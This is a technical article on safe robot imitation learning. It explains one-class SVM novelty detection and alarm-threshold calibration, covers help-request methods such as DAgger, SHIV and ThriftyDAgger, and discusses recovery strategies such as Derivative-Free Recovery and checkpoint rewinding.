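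The bound can be very loose. In the three-state example, g is 0.056 at the point 0.5 and L is 0.86, which guarantees a distance of 0.066, while the true distance is 0.5. Outside the support, |g| never exceeds ρ, so the guaranteed distance never exceeds ρ/L, which is less than 1.65 kernel widths however far away the robot is.

The slope has a tighter bound when ρ is small. No support vector has a kernel sum above ρ, so ‖w‖² is at most ρ. Φ(x) and Φ(y) are at most √(2γ)‖x − y‖ apart. Multiplying the limits on ‖w‖ and on this distance gives a slope of at most √(2γρ), which is lower than √(2γ/e) when ρ is below about 0.37. With γ = 5 and ρ = 0.1, the slope is at most 1, and the guaranteed distance nearly doubles.

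If each time step has its own classifier, these bounds hold only within one classifier. The value can jump when the step counter advances, even if the robot has not moved.

### Software may use a different scale

The bounds above assume that the weights sum to 1. *LIBSVM*, Chang and Lin's guide to an early version of the library, describes a rescaled problem in which each weight can be as large as 1 and the weights sum to νm, which multiplies every decision value by νm.

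scikit-learn builds its one-class SVM on LIBSVM, and an example in its current documentation shows that the rescaling is still there. The training states are 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1, with ν = 0.5 and γ = 1, and the kernel sums range from 1.73 to 2.06. This would be impossible if the weights summed to 1, since no similarity exceeds 1. Weights that sum to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 reproduce the published numbers. States 0 and 1 get a weight of 1 each, and the remaining 0.5 goes to state 0.44. The kernel sum at state 0 is then 1 + 0.368 + 0.5 × 0.824 = 1.78.

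For 2,000 states and ν = 0.05, the factor is 100. A threshold of −0.02 on the scale used here becomes −2 in scikit-learn, and the slope bound at γ = 5 becomes 192. The factor grows with the dataset. If someone adds 500 states and refits but keeps the scikit-learn threshold at −2, it corresponds to −0.016 here, so the change in scale alone makes the alarm slightly more sensitive.

Dividing the output by the sum of the weights, which scikit-learn stores as `dual_coef_`, restores the original scale. Dividing by ρ also works and gives a value that starts at −1 for completely unfamiliar states. Neither makes a threshold reusable after refitting with other data, features or widths, because refitting changes the shape of g as well as its scale.

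The default ν in scikit-learn is 0.5, so a fit with default settings may leave up to half of the demonstration states outside the boundary. Some anomaly-detection packages also flip the sign, so that a high value means abnormal.

### Why zero is a poor threshold

Suppose the classifier rejects 5% of the states in normal runs, which is about what ν = 0.05 suggests, and an alarm goes off at the first negative value. If the rejections were independent, the chance that a normal run of 100 steps raised an alarm would be

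1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

To bring this down to 5%, the classifier could reject only about one normal state in 2,000.

Rejections on a robot are not independent, because a state that is slightly unusual at one step will probably still be unusual at the next. The false-alarm rate for whole runs depends heavily on how the rejected 5% are distributed:

| Where the rejected states are | Normal runs with an alarm |
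|---|---|
| Spread independently over all steps | 99.4% |
| In independent blocks of 10 steps | 40% |
| All in the same 5% of runs | 5% |
| At the same five steps of every run | 100% |

The last case occurs when a pooled classifier leaves out the start of the task. Correlation within a run usually reduces false alarms, but the alarm is useless if the classifier always rejects one phase of the task. ν alone doesn't determine which row best describes a particular robot.

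### Calibrating on whole runs

Measuring the false-alarm rate on whole runs is simpler. The operator lets the learned policy run until it has succeeded 19 times, records the lowest g in each successful run, and sets τ to the smallest of these 19 values. The alarm then goes off when g drops below τ.

If the next successful run is exchangeable with these 19, meaning that all orderings of the 20 runs are equally likely, then each run is equally likely to contain the lowest value. The chance that the new run falls below all the others is therefore at most 1 in 20. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn held-out examples into error guarantees. The steps within a run don't have to be independent, because each run contributes a single number. More generally, if τ is the k-th smallest value from n calibration runs, the false-alarm rate is at most k/(n + 1).

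The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so the true rate for any particular set may be higher. With 19 runs, there is about a one in seven chance that it is above 10%. With 99 runs and the fifth-smallest value as the threshold, that chance drops to about one in 40.

The alarm has to be off during the calibration runs. If it interrupted them, runs with low values could not finish and so would not be counted as successes, and τ would be too high. Someone therefore has to supervise the robot without the monitor during these runs. If the policy succeeds 60% of the time, collecting 19 successes takes about 32 attempts.

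The guarantee on false alarms applies only to new runs of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. Held-out expert demonstrations already exist, but a learned policy that succeeds may still be slower or jerkier than the expert, and a threshold set from expert runs would then cause more false alarms than the guarantee allows. Rolland and colleagues calibrate on expert demonstrations, using half of them to build the detector and the other half to set its limits, so their guarantee would strictly apply to another demonstration by the expert. This is convenient when the policy does not exist yet or is dangerous to run, but it does not establish how often a good policy run will cause an alarm.

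Runs used to choose the kernel width or the features should not also be used to set the threshold, since those choices may have been tuned to the values from those runs. Retraining the policy also requires new calibration runs.

### A threshold that changes during the run

A constant threshold has to allow for the most variable part of the task. If g normally dips to −0.06 when the arm first touches the cylinder, τ must be about that low throughout, and the alarm will miss smaller deviations on the approach. FAIL-Detect avoids this with a limit for each time step. Its scores rise when something looks abnormal, so an OCSVM would use aₜ = −g(xₜ). Xu and colleagues build the limit as follows:

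1. Collect successful runs of the learned policy and split them into two groups, A and B.
2. At each time step t, average the scores of group A to get μₜ.
3. Measure how much the scores in group A vary at each step. One option is to set the spread sₜ to the largest distance from μₜ at that step, after dropping the runs with the most extreme deviations. Another is to use the same spread at every step.
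4. For each run in group B, find the largest scaled deviation, D = max over t of (aₜ − μₜ)/sₜ.
5. Set h to the 95% quantile of these values of D.
6. Raise an alarm as soon as aₜ > μₜ + h·sₜ.

The published formula for step 4 subtracts the score from the mean, which would measure how far runs fall below the mean. An upper limit needs the reverse subtraction, as shown here. Group A determines the shape of the band and group B its width, so that the runs in B relate to that shape in the same way as a new successful run. Each run in B again contributes only the value at its worst moment, so the 5% applies to the whole run.

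Suppose μₜ is −0.05 on the approach and 0 at first contact, with spreads of 0.01 and 0.04, and h is 1.5. The limits on aₜ are then −0.035 and 0.06, so the alarm goes off when g is below +0.035 on the approach and below −0.06 at contact. A state inside the estimated support can therefore cause an alarm on the approach.

The method needs a fair number of runs. In simulation, Xu and colleagues had 70 to 90 successful runs in group B for each diffusion policy, and over 500 for each policy trained with flow matching, a related method that generates actions faster. On real robots they had 12 to 23, and five of the eight configurations had fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% guarantee. With 12 runs, even a band wide enough to contain them all guarantees only a rate of 1 in 13, or 7.7%. Changing the target rate between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robots, which Xu and colleagues attributed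 to the small number of runs.

Using STAC's scores, they compared the band with a constant threshold. The band raised the alarm earlier in all eight simulated settings. In the task of placing a square nut on a rod, for instance, the average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119. The average run took 151 steps, so detection at 352 is not much use. Weighted accuracy, which weights failures and successes according to the success rate, improved in five settings and got worse in three.

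STAC may be an unusually favourable case for the band, because its original threshold applies to a running total of the disagreement between successive plans. This total can only grow, so a constant threshold has to be high enough to allow for the total at the end of a normal run and will tend to trigger late. The values of g do not accumulate, so an OCSVM might gain less from the band.

### What the guarantee does not cover

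Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures. An alarm that never goes off has a false-alarm rate of zero, so it satisfies any limit on false alarms. Estimating the rate of missed failures requires failed runs, even if the detector was trained without them.

For an OCSVM, this can happen by accident. If one successful calibration run passes through a completely unfamiliar state, its lowest g is almost −ρ, and so is the threshold τ. No later state can score meaningfully below that. Comparing τ with −ρ after every calibration can catch the problem. If they are nearly equal, the kernel may be too narrow, or the features may include something irrelevant that changed.

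When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. In one of the simulated tasks used by Xu and colleagues, the policy placed a can in a bin in 98% of runs. Suppose a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 80% of the failures. In 1,000 runs it would raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about three in four alarms would be false. An operator who sees mostly false alarms every day may start to ignore all alarms.

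Exchangeability fails when conditions change, and the effect is hard to predict. When Xu and colleagues moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through a simulated run, bands from ordinary runs still worked well, but they did not work well in tests with unfamiliar towels on a real robot. Recalibrating with enough successful runs from the new setting restores the guarantee, though these may be hard to get if the policy often fails.

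### Smoothing, consecutive steps and delay

A single noisy reading can push g below the threshold for one step. A moving average over the last w values reduces this but delays the alarm. Suppose g has been steady at a, drops abruptly to −b and stays there. The average falls below τ after j steps, where j is the smallest whole number with

j > w(a − τ)/(a + b)

With a = 0.05, b = 0.2, τ = −0.03 and w = 10, the alarm comes at the fourth low value instead of the first, a delay of 0.3 seconds at ten checks per second. A larger departure does not shorten the delay much, because b cannot exceed ρ.

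Another option is to warn only after g has been below the threshold for several steps in a row. If each normal state has an independent 5% chance of being rejected, requiring two consecutive rejections cuts the false-alarm rate for a 100-step run from 99.4% to about 21%, and requiring three cuts it to about 1.2%. But if rejections come in blocks of 10, the rate stays at 40% even when three are required. Robot data probably lies between these cases.

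Requiring c consecutive low values delays the alarm by c − 1 checks. If the monitor runs only when the policy plans, and each plan covers eight actions, requiring three consecutive low values delays the alarm by 16 actions. A value that hovers around the threshold may never stay below it long enough to trigger the alarm, so some monitors might do better with a rule such as three low values out of the last five. Rolland and colleagues use a similar rule across image patches, raising an alarm only when a chosen fraction of them exceed their limits.

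Calibration should use the same rule as the monitor. Waiting for three low values in a row is equivalent to checking whether the highest of the last three values is below τ. Calibration can therefore use the lowest of these three-value maxima in each run instead of the lowest g, and 19 runs still give a limit of 5%. This raises the threshold, because brief dips in the calibration runs no longer pull it down. The monitor can then detect a mild but lasting drift that it would otherwise miss, but it reacts two checks later to an abrupt departure. The delay outweighs the benefit if the arm can push the cylinder into a forbidden zone within two checks.

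## Asking the expert for help outside the support

When the alarm goes off, the robot can ask the expert what to do. The answer is also a training example from a part of the task that the demonstrations did not cover, so the robot may need less help on later runs.

### DAgger and its labelling burden

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2010 for training a policy on the states it visits itself:

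1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the robot run this policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

If the robot pushes the cylinder too far left, the expert's labels for those states show how to bring it back. In the standard version, the robot keeps control, except that the expert can choose some of the actions in early rounds.

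Ross and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the total cost of the best resulting policy is at most uTε above the expert's. ε is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is then 0.1 mistakes, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

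In the racing game Super Tux Kart, extra expert laps did not improve a cloned policy, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Each round used about 1,000 labels, so a person had to provide roughly 15,000 steering corrections for one track.

People are also not very good at this kind of labelling. Laskey had participants steer a robot by remote control and then try to reproduce their own commands by labelling the recorded states. The labels' correlation with the original commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation. He attributes this to the fact that people constantly adjust to what they see the robot do while steering, but don't see the effect of a correction when labelling a recording.

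### Asking only in unfamiliar states

In 2013, Kim and Pineau, in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*, raised two objections to DAgger. It asks for a label at every step, and it lets a half-trained policy act without giving the expert any way to intervene. Their method asks for help only when the current state x is far from the n states in a dataset D, as measured by:

MMD(x, D)² = k(x, x) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

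With a Gaussian kernel, the first term is 1 and the last term does not depend on x, so for a single dataset, thresholding this distance is the same as thresholding a kernel density estimate.

If the expert's action differs enough from the policy's, the robot carries out the expert's action and saves the example. Otherwise, it carries out the policy's action. The method trains a new policy on each round of saved examples, and at every step the robot uses the policy whose training data is closest to the current state.

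Kim and Pineau tested this on a simulated car that had to reach 7 metres per second and stay there. DAgger used labels on speeds above 16 metres per second, while their method came close to the expert's reward after one round. But the robot has to store all the data and compare each new state with it, and the number of policies grows with every round.

### SHIV's two classifiers

SHIV, which Laskey and co-authors introduced in 2016, trains a single policy and uses one-class SVMs to decide when to ask. After each round of training it does the following:

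1. Compare the policy's action with the expert's label at every training state. Put the state in a "good" set if the error is at most ε, and in a "bad" set otherwise.
2. Fit one OCSVM, g_s, to the good set and another, g_r, to the bad set.
3. Run the policy, and ask for a label at every state x unless g_s(x) > 0 and g_r(x) < 0.
4. Add the new labels to the data and retrain.

In the cylinder task, g_s would prompt a question to the expert if the cylinder were somewhere new. But the policy might also push badly in a narrow passage that appears in every demonstration, so g_r roughly estimates where the policy is incompetent despite having data.

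Laskey set ν to 0.1 for g_s and 0.001 for g_r, so g_r leaves out almost none of the known mistakes. But an isolated mistake, like any isolated training state, hardly extends the region beyond itself, so the robot may not ask for help in states only slightly different from it.

The bad set also depends on training error. For discrete actions, Laskey sets ε to zero, so a policy flexible enough to match every training label leaves the bad set empty, and only g_s remains. In his grasping experiment, with continuous actions, he set ε to the median error, which puts about half the states in the bad set however good the policy is.

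In SHIV the expert only labels states and never takes control. Laskey gives two reasons: taking over would change which states the robot visits, which can hurt learning, and would require the expert to be available all the time. But the robot then keeps acting in states the classifiers have already flagged. This is fine in a simulator but could be dangerous with a real arm near a forbidden zone.

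### Why confidence and committees can miss a shift

Active learning means choosing which examples to label. Its standard methods assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, in which case it makes sense to ask for labels near the classifier's decision boundary. DAgger breaks this assumption in every round, because retraining the policy changes the states it visits.

Suppose a linear classifier steers a car left or right, and the car asks for help when its state is within 1 unit of the decision boundary. All the training states are within 3 units of the boundary. If a new policy takes the car to a state 8 units from the boundary, the classifier will be more confident than it was on any training example, so the car won't ask for help.

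Laskey's committee had three linear classifiers, each trained on 80% of the data, so all three could easily predict the same wrong action for a state 8 units out. A one-class SVM with a suitable kernel width would reject that state whatever action the policy proposes.

Laskey compared the methods on 50 simulated tracks. He fitted each one to the initial demonstrations, ran the first learned policy, and measured the share of risky states that the method classified as safe. The plain OCSVM missed a smaller share of risky states than the confidence, committee and maximum mean discrepancy methods. SHIV did even better, with about half the error rate of maximum mean discrepancy.

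This supports the argument about shifting states, but the comparison counts only misses, so a method that requested help everywhere would get a perfect score. Laskey did not set the thresholds so that all the methods requested help equally often, and SHIV's second classifier can only add requests to those that g_s already triggers. Some of SHIV's advantage may therefore come from requesting help more often.

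### Fewer queries in driving and grasping

SHIV's main experiments measured how many labels it needed to perform as well as DAgger.

**Driving.** This task, also used in the kernel-width sweep, had 27,926 image features. The car had to follow a polygonal track by choosing between three steering angles. A planning program served as the expert and drove two laps to provide the initial data, and the learner then trained for six rounds. Averaged over 40 tracks, SHIV needed 71% fewer queries than DAgger to approach the expert's performance.

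In a test of grasping in clutter, a person used a game controller to guide a simulated arm to an object without knocking others off a table. The state was 22 numbers describing the poses of six objects, three joint angles and the gripper. The person gave one demonstration and then labelled states until the policy succeeded without knocking anything off. Over eight trials, SHIV needed 64% fewer queries.

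The 2016 conference paper tested surgical needle insertion on a physical robot with a 16-dimensional state. The paper's summary of its overall results reports up to 70% fewer queries than DAgger. Laskey's thesis repeats that figure but gives no separate result for the needle task.

The driving experiment is the more thorough of the two simulated ones, but its expert was a program, which doesn't tire and can label isolated states as easily as whole runs. A 71% cut in queries may save a person less than 71% of the effort, because a person who is asked about isolated states has to work out the situation each time. Only the grasping experiment used human labels, and its eight trials are a small sample.

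Laskey notes that a badly chosen kernel width can stop SHIV from querying the expert, which reduces it to behaviour cloning, and that refitting the classifiers every round can become slow on large datasets. When he tested DAgger-style training with people, policies trained on their corrections did worse than policies trained on their ordinary demonstrations. SHIV reduces the number of corrections but does not improve their quality.

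### Stopping the robot and handing over control

Most later methods let the expert take control, so that the training data comes from someone who can see the effects of their actions. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, train a discriminator, a network whose output D is high for state-action pairs that look like the expert's and low for those that look like the policy's. If D stays below 0.5 for β steps in a row, the robot stops and the expert is asked whether it is about to fail. If the expert says yes, they steer the robot to a state from which the policy should be able to finish the task.

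The expert's answers also adjust the alarm. A false alarm raises β by 1, and a failure the expert has to catch without an alarm lowers it by 3. β therefore settles where false alarms are about three times as common as misses. This ratio suits a robot that can safely pause, so Ablett and colleagues limit the method to slow tasks.

In three simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained this way succeeded more than 80% of the time after at most 50 minutes of running. The failure prediction was less convincing. In 200 test runs per task, it was better than guessing in most cases, but an ensemble of ten policies sometimes predicted failures better. More data did not consistently help. Averages of D suggested that β would have to be at least 30 to 50 steps, depending on the task, for the predictions to be right more often than not. That is a wait of 3 to 5 seconds in runs that last 7 or 8 seconds.

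Unlike an OCSVM, the discriminator learns from the policy's own behaviour, so it can detect the policy's frequent mistakes. But it classifies nearly everything the policy does as non-expert, including good actions. If the policy matched the expert exactly, the ideal discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere, which is exactly the cut-off.

### Adding the risk of failure

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that novelty is not enough because a familiar state can still require great precision. Their robot hands over control if either of two scores is too high:

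- **Novelty** is the variance of the actions proposed by an ensemble of policies. This is a form of committee disagreement, with the weakness that Laskey described. Hoque and colleagues use it because estimating the support is hard in high dimensions.
- **Risk** is 1 − Q(x, u), where Q estimates the probability of reaching the goal after action u in state x, discounted so that later success counts for less. A network learns Q from records of which states reached the goal.

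The user sets a budget for handovers to the expert, such as 1% of time steps. The thresholds for novelty and risk are then each set at the 99th percentile of that score over the states the robot has visited so far. A budget is easier to choose than a kernel width or a raw threshold, but it controls the expert's workload and not the false-alarm rate, because about 1% of states will exceed each threshold even under a very good policy. The total can exceed the budget because either score can trigger a handover. In the main experiment, novelty triggered handovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, nearly twice the 1% target in total.

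The expert keeps control until the policy would choose an action similar to the expert's and the risk is below its median. This threshold is stricter than the one for asking for help, which stops control from switching back and forth.

The main experiment simulated an arm picking up a ring and placing it over a cylinder. In SafeDAgger, the robot requests help when it predicts that its action will differ from the expert's. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with longer interventions. In HG-DAgger, the expert watches and decides when to step in. The numbers of interventions and expert actions are averages per successful training episode.

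| Method | Interventions | Expert actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
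| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

Removing either score lowered the success rate, but the version without risk also received less than a fifth as many expert actions per episode, so part of the difference could be due to the amount of training data rather than the choice of states. With help available, removing novelty hurt performance more than removing risk, so measuring unfamiliarity was still useful.

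Whether ThriftyDAgger saves the expert time depends on how long each switch takes. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as the number of interventions multiplied by the sum of the switching delay and the length of an intervention. Based on the averages in the table, ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower than SafeDAgger's if a switch takes longer than about eight time steps. It probably takes that long for someone who has to stop other work and find the controls.

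In one test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and asked for help 7.9 times, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10.0 requests for LazyDAgger. Participants also found 33.0 pairs of cards, compared with 20.9. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 runs, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for behaviour cloning. With help, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 15.

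### Help requests in 2025 and 2026

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) presents a robot that learns when to ask for help by imitating a human's decisions about when to intervene. In a driving simulator, it shows an uncertainty estimate failing to predict a safety violation and, at another time, requesting help when the car was driving correctly. A rule learned from interventions can reflect what the human considers dangerous, which an OCSVM fitted to states can't. But the rule needs examples of interventions first, so someone has to watch the robot while it is still unreliable.

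*Reward-DAgger* (2026) bases requests for human takeover on task progress. It estimates progress with a general-purpose reward model and compares the estimates on two timescales. This could detect a robot that is stuck in a familiar position, where g_s would stay positive. In simulation, the policy's success rate rose over three rounds, and the method produced larger gains per unit of human effort than the alternatives tested.

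*Reward-DAgger* also criticises triggers that need retraining or recalibration whenever the policy changes. This criticism applies to SHIV, which refits both classifiers every round, although g_s alone could stay fixed if it were fitted only to the original demonstrations. A general reward model may judge progress poorly on an unfamiliar task, but it only determines when the robot asks for help. The policy still learns from the expert's corrections, so a badly timed request wastes the expert's time but doesn't add a wrong label to the training data.

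## Stopping the robot or steering it back

If no expert is available when the alarm goes off, the robot has to stop or find its own way back to familiar states. Lee and colleagues tested both options in 2018. Their method for steering back, Derivative-Free Recovery (DFR), uses the decision value g to decide when to take control from the learned policy and which way to move.

### The switching rule

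At time step t, the learned policy proposes an action û for the current state x. The robot carries it out only if

g_t(x) > λ‖û‖

where g_t is the classifier for that time step and ‖û‖ is the size of the action. The setting λ converts the size of an action into the amount by which g might fall, so a large push needs a larger margin than a small one. If the margin is too small, the recovery policy takes over:

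1. Try a random action much smaller than g_t(x)/λ.
2. Check whether g_t rose. If it didn't, reverse the direction.
3. Take a short step of length η in the chosen direction, with η also below g_t(x)/λ.
4. Compute the learned policy's action at the new state and apply the switching rule again.

The robot has to experiment like this because it has no model of what its actions do. The slope of g with respect to the state is easy to calculate, but the robot can only change the state through its actions, and the physics of pushing makes their effects hard to predict. It also can't compare several actions from the same state, since each action changes the state.

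For example, if γ = 5 and the state never changes by more than the size of the action, the bound on the slope of g gives λ = 1.92. Suppose g is 0.10 and the learned policy proposes a push of size 0.08.

- The push needs a margin of 1.92 × 0.08 ≈ 0.154, so the recovery policy takes over. It may move at most 0.10/1.92 ≈ 0.052 in total.
- A random action of size 0.005 lowers g to 0.096. The robot reverses direction and takes a step of 0.04, which raises g to 0.125.
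- The learned policy now proposes a push of 0.07, which needs a margin of 0.134. This is still too much, so recovery continues.
- The next random action raises g to 0.129. The robot keeps that direction, and another step of 0.04 brings g to 0.15. If the learned policy still proposes a push of 0.07, the robot carries it out.

With seven independent controls, the slope along a random direction is on average only about 31% of the steepest slope, so recovery may take many such cycles. Reversing an action also doesn't always undo it. If the random action nudges the cylinder further left, the reverse action pulls the arm back but leaves the cylinder where it is.

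The rule also limits how far the learned policy can move in one step. If g never exceeds 0.06 in the estimated support, the largest action the policy can take with λ = 1.92 is about 0.03. A policy that normally makes larger movements would never regain control. Lee and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune. A smaller value avoids this problem but may lose the safety guarantee.

### The safety proof

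Lee and colleagues prove that the robot never enters an unsafe state under these conditions:

- The robot starts inside the estimated support.
- An action of size ‖u‖ changes the state by at most K‖u‖, for some constant K.
- The slope of g_t is at most L, which a Gaussian kernel ensures.
- The estimated support contains no unsafe states.

They set λ = LK. One action can then lower g_t by at most LK‖u‖:

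g_t(x_{t+1}) ≥ g_t(x_t) − LK‖u_t‖

The switching rule allows the learned policy's action only if the right-hand side is positive. During recovery, the random action and the step after it together use up at most g_t(x_t)/(LK), so g_t can't fall below zero. By induction, the robot stays inside the estimated support, where every state is safe.

Because of the first condition, the rule allows no movement at a state where g is exactly 0. Many demonstration states lie on this boundary, and with a very narrow kernel all of them do, so a robot that starts exactly where the expert once started may be unable to move.

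The second condition requires that an action of size zero leave the state unchanged. A rolling cylinder violates this because it keeps moving after the robot stops, so Lee and colleagues changed the simulated task so that objects had no lasting momentum. Even without momentum, a tiny push can topple a tall object. K would have to be large enough to cover that, and the robot would then have to move very slowly everywhere.

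A wide kernel can violate the last condition. In the earlier example with two routes 40 cm apart and γ = 5, the estimated support includes the obstacle between them. The proof then guarantees only that the robot stays in a region that contains the obstacle. Recovery makes this worse because g can be higher halfway between the routes than on them, so a robot just inside the region would move towards the obstacle to increase g.

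### One classifier too many

There is also a gap in the proof itself. The bound above concerns one classifier, g_t, at two states. But the proof applies it to the classifier for the next time step:

g_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) ≥ g_t(x_t) − LK‖u_t‖

This doesn't follow, because g_{t+1} comes from different data and can be negative where g_t is positive. In Lee and colleagues' example of the disappearing start states, every demonstration moves from region B₀ to the separate region B₁ after one step. If the two classifiers estimate these regions accurately, the rule at step 0 allows only actions that keep the robot inside B₀, which blocks the movement the expert made every time. At step 1, the robot is therefore outside B₁ and g₁ is negative.

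The recovery part of the proof doesn't have this problem, because t stays fixed until the learned policy acts again. Using one classifier for all time steps would repair the rest of the proof. So would checking the next classifier at the current state and allowing the action only if g_{t+1}(x_t) > λ‖û‖, because the same bound then gives g_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) > 0. This second repair works only if the regions for consecutive steps overlap enough, since the robot must already be inside the next region before it moves.

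### When g is already negative

Suppose someone bumps the table and g drops to −0.02. The learned policy can't act, because λ‖û‖ is never negative. The recovery policy can't act either, because the size of its random action would have to be below −0.02/1.92, and a size can't be negative. The published algorithm therefore has no valid action when recovery is most needed.

An implementation has to add a rule for this case. The robot could stop, or it could keep climbing g with a small fixed step. The fixed step has no safety guarantee, and the robot may cross a forbidden zone on the way back, because g contains no information about what lies outside the region. Far from the demonstrations, g is also too flat to climb, so the robot would have to compare the logarithm of the kernel sum instead.

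### The 2018 experiments

In the cylinder task, the expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning that provided up to 120 demonstrations per trial. Lee and colleagues set ν to 0.05 and chose γ on held-out expert runs. They compared the learned policy alone, DFR, and early stopping, which halts the robot permanently when it gets close to the boundary. For each number of demonstrations, they ran 10 trials with 60 test runs each.

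Averaged over all dataset sizes, DFR had 83% fewer collisions than the learned policy alone, and its completion rate was 65% of that policy's. With more demonstrations, DFR's completion rate came close to the learned policy's. Early stopping also had few collisions but completed fewer runs than DFR. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from staying inside the boundary, while steering mainly helps the robot finish.

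In simulation, DFR took an average of 1.50 seconds per run, compared with 0.13 for the learned policy alone and 0.07 for early stopping. A physical arm would have to move and settle twice per recovery cycle, and Lee and colleagues allowed up to 500 cycles per recovery. If each movement took 0.2 seconds, a 500-cycle recovery would last more than three minutes.

In a test of 50 recoveries using the random search, g rose almost steadily on average, though a few runs never reached the level needed to hand back control.

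The second experiment used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to follow a red line drawn on gauze while a motorised platform moved the gauze. A camera measured the distance to the line and the position of the instrument. A run counted as a collision if the instrument strayed more than 4 mm from the line, and as complete if it followed at least 40 mm of the line without a collision.

| | Completed | Halted | Collided |
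|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| With DFR | 52% | 36% | 12% |

Stopping can only cut runs short, so steering must have raised the completion rate by rescuing some of them. It did so even though the moving platform violates the condition that the state changes only when the robot acts.

The comparison probably makes DFR look better than it is, however. The demonstrations (more than 50) came from a controller that ignored the camera, on gauze that didn't move, so they contained no corrections for the policy to learn. The familiar states were also the ones close to the line, so climbing g was nearly the same as steering back to the line. A simple controller could have done that using the measured distance. A task where the way back is less obvious would be a harder test.

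### When stopping is unsafe

Lee and colleagues consider a halted run strictly better than a collision, since someone can often reset the task and try again. That is reasonable for an arm beside a stationary cylinder, but it depends on the surroundings staying safe while the robot does nothing.

A moving vehicle needs distance to stop. A robot that travels at 1 unit per second and can brake at 4 units per second squared needs 0.125 units. With γ = 5, the slope bound guarantees that the robot stops inside the estimated support only if g is at least 1.92 × 0.125 = 0.24 when braking starts, so an alarm at g = 0 would be too late. Hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision.

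If the robot is holding a load, cutting the power may drop it, while freezing the arm leaves the motors holding the weight until someone arrives. A surgical instrument that freezes while pulling on tissue keeps pulling, and if the patient moves, the tissue moves relative to the instrument.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of stopping mechanisms, points out that an escalator's emergency stop can itself injure riders. A gentler "glide stop" exists for non-emergencies, and process plants shut down in a fixed sequence. A robot could similarly lower its load, open the gripper and retract. But it must be able to do this from wherever it is when the alarm goes off, which is a good reason to begin while g is still positive.

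### Returning to a checkpoint

The robot can also return to a specific earlier point in the task instead of climbing back a little at a time. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find good restart points in videos of the demonstrations, such as the moment just after a grasp closes. It stores the learned policy's internal features for one typical example of each. During a run, the robot tracks which stored example the current scene most resembles and records its joint positions at the closest match. When the alarm goes off, it moves back to those positions, discards the actions it had planned, and lets the policy try again.

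Zheng and colleagues tested this on six tasks with a real two-armed robot, with 20 runs per task and condition. In the disturbed runs, a person moved objects or reopened drawers until part of the task failed. They tried their own alarm, which measures disagreement between successive plans, and the alarm from FAIL-Detect.

| Alarm | Recovery | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
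| None | None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Plan disagreement | Rewind until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| FAIL-Detect | Return to checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Plan disagreement | Return to checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |

Rewinding only until the alarm cleared barely helped, because the robot stopped at a point on the same path that had just led to the failure. DFR also hands control back as soon as g is high enough. It gets there by climbing g instead of retracing its path, so the result may not carry over exactly, but a recovery policy should probably go well past the threshold before letting the learned policy resume.

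The choice of restart point also matters when demonstrations differ. In a simulated task of closing a fridge, experts closed the doors in different orders. Success fell from 70% to 62% when Zheng and colleagues used an average over demonstrations as the restart point instead of a typical example. Such an average may not correspond to any real state.

Returning to a checkpoint moves the robot back but not the objects. If a cup has fallen off the table, the arm can return to its earlier position and find nothing to grasp. The system can choose an earlier checkpoint when the current scene resembles the scene at that checkpoint, but Zheng and colleagues leave checking the scene before a recovery to future work. The direct path back was clear in all their tasks. For cluttered workspaces, they suggest retracing the recorded movements or using a motion planner.

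During training, when the robot can simply start again, a reset can replace recovery altogether. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, end a reinforcement-learning run with no further reward when the robot leaves a set of states based on the expert's visits. Suppose a run lasts H steps and each step earns a reward of at most 1. If h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s during a run, the best policy within the set earns less than the expert by at most

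H × Σ h(s), summed over the excluded states

If H = 100 and the visit probabilities of the excluded states add up to 0.01, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 100. In a small grid world, removing the half of the states that the expert visited least made learning much faster and barely changed the final performance. Ten expert runs were enough to choose a very good set of states in this case.

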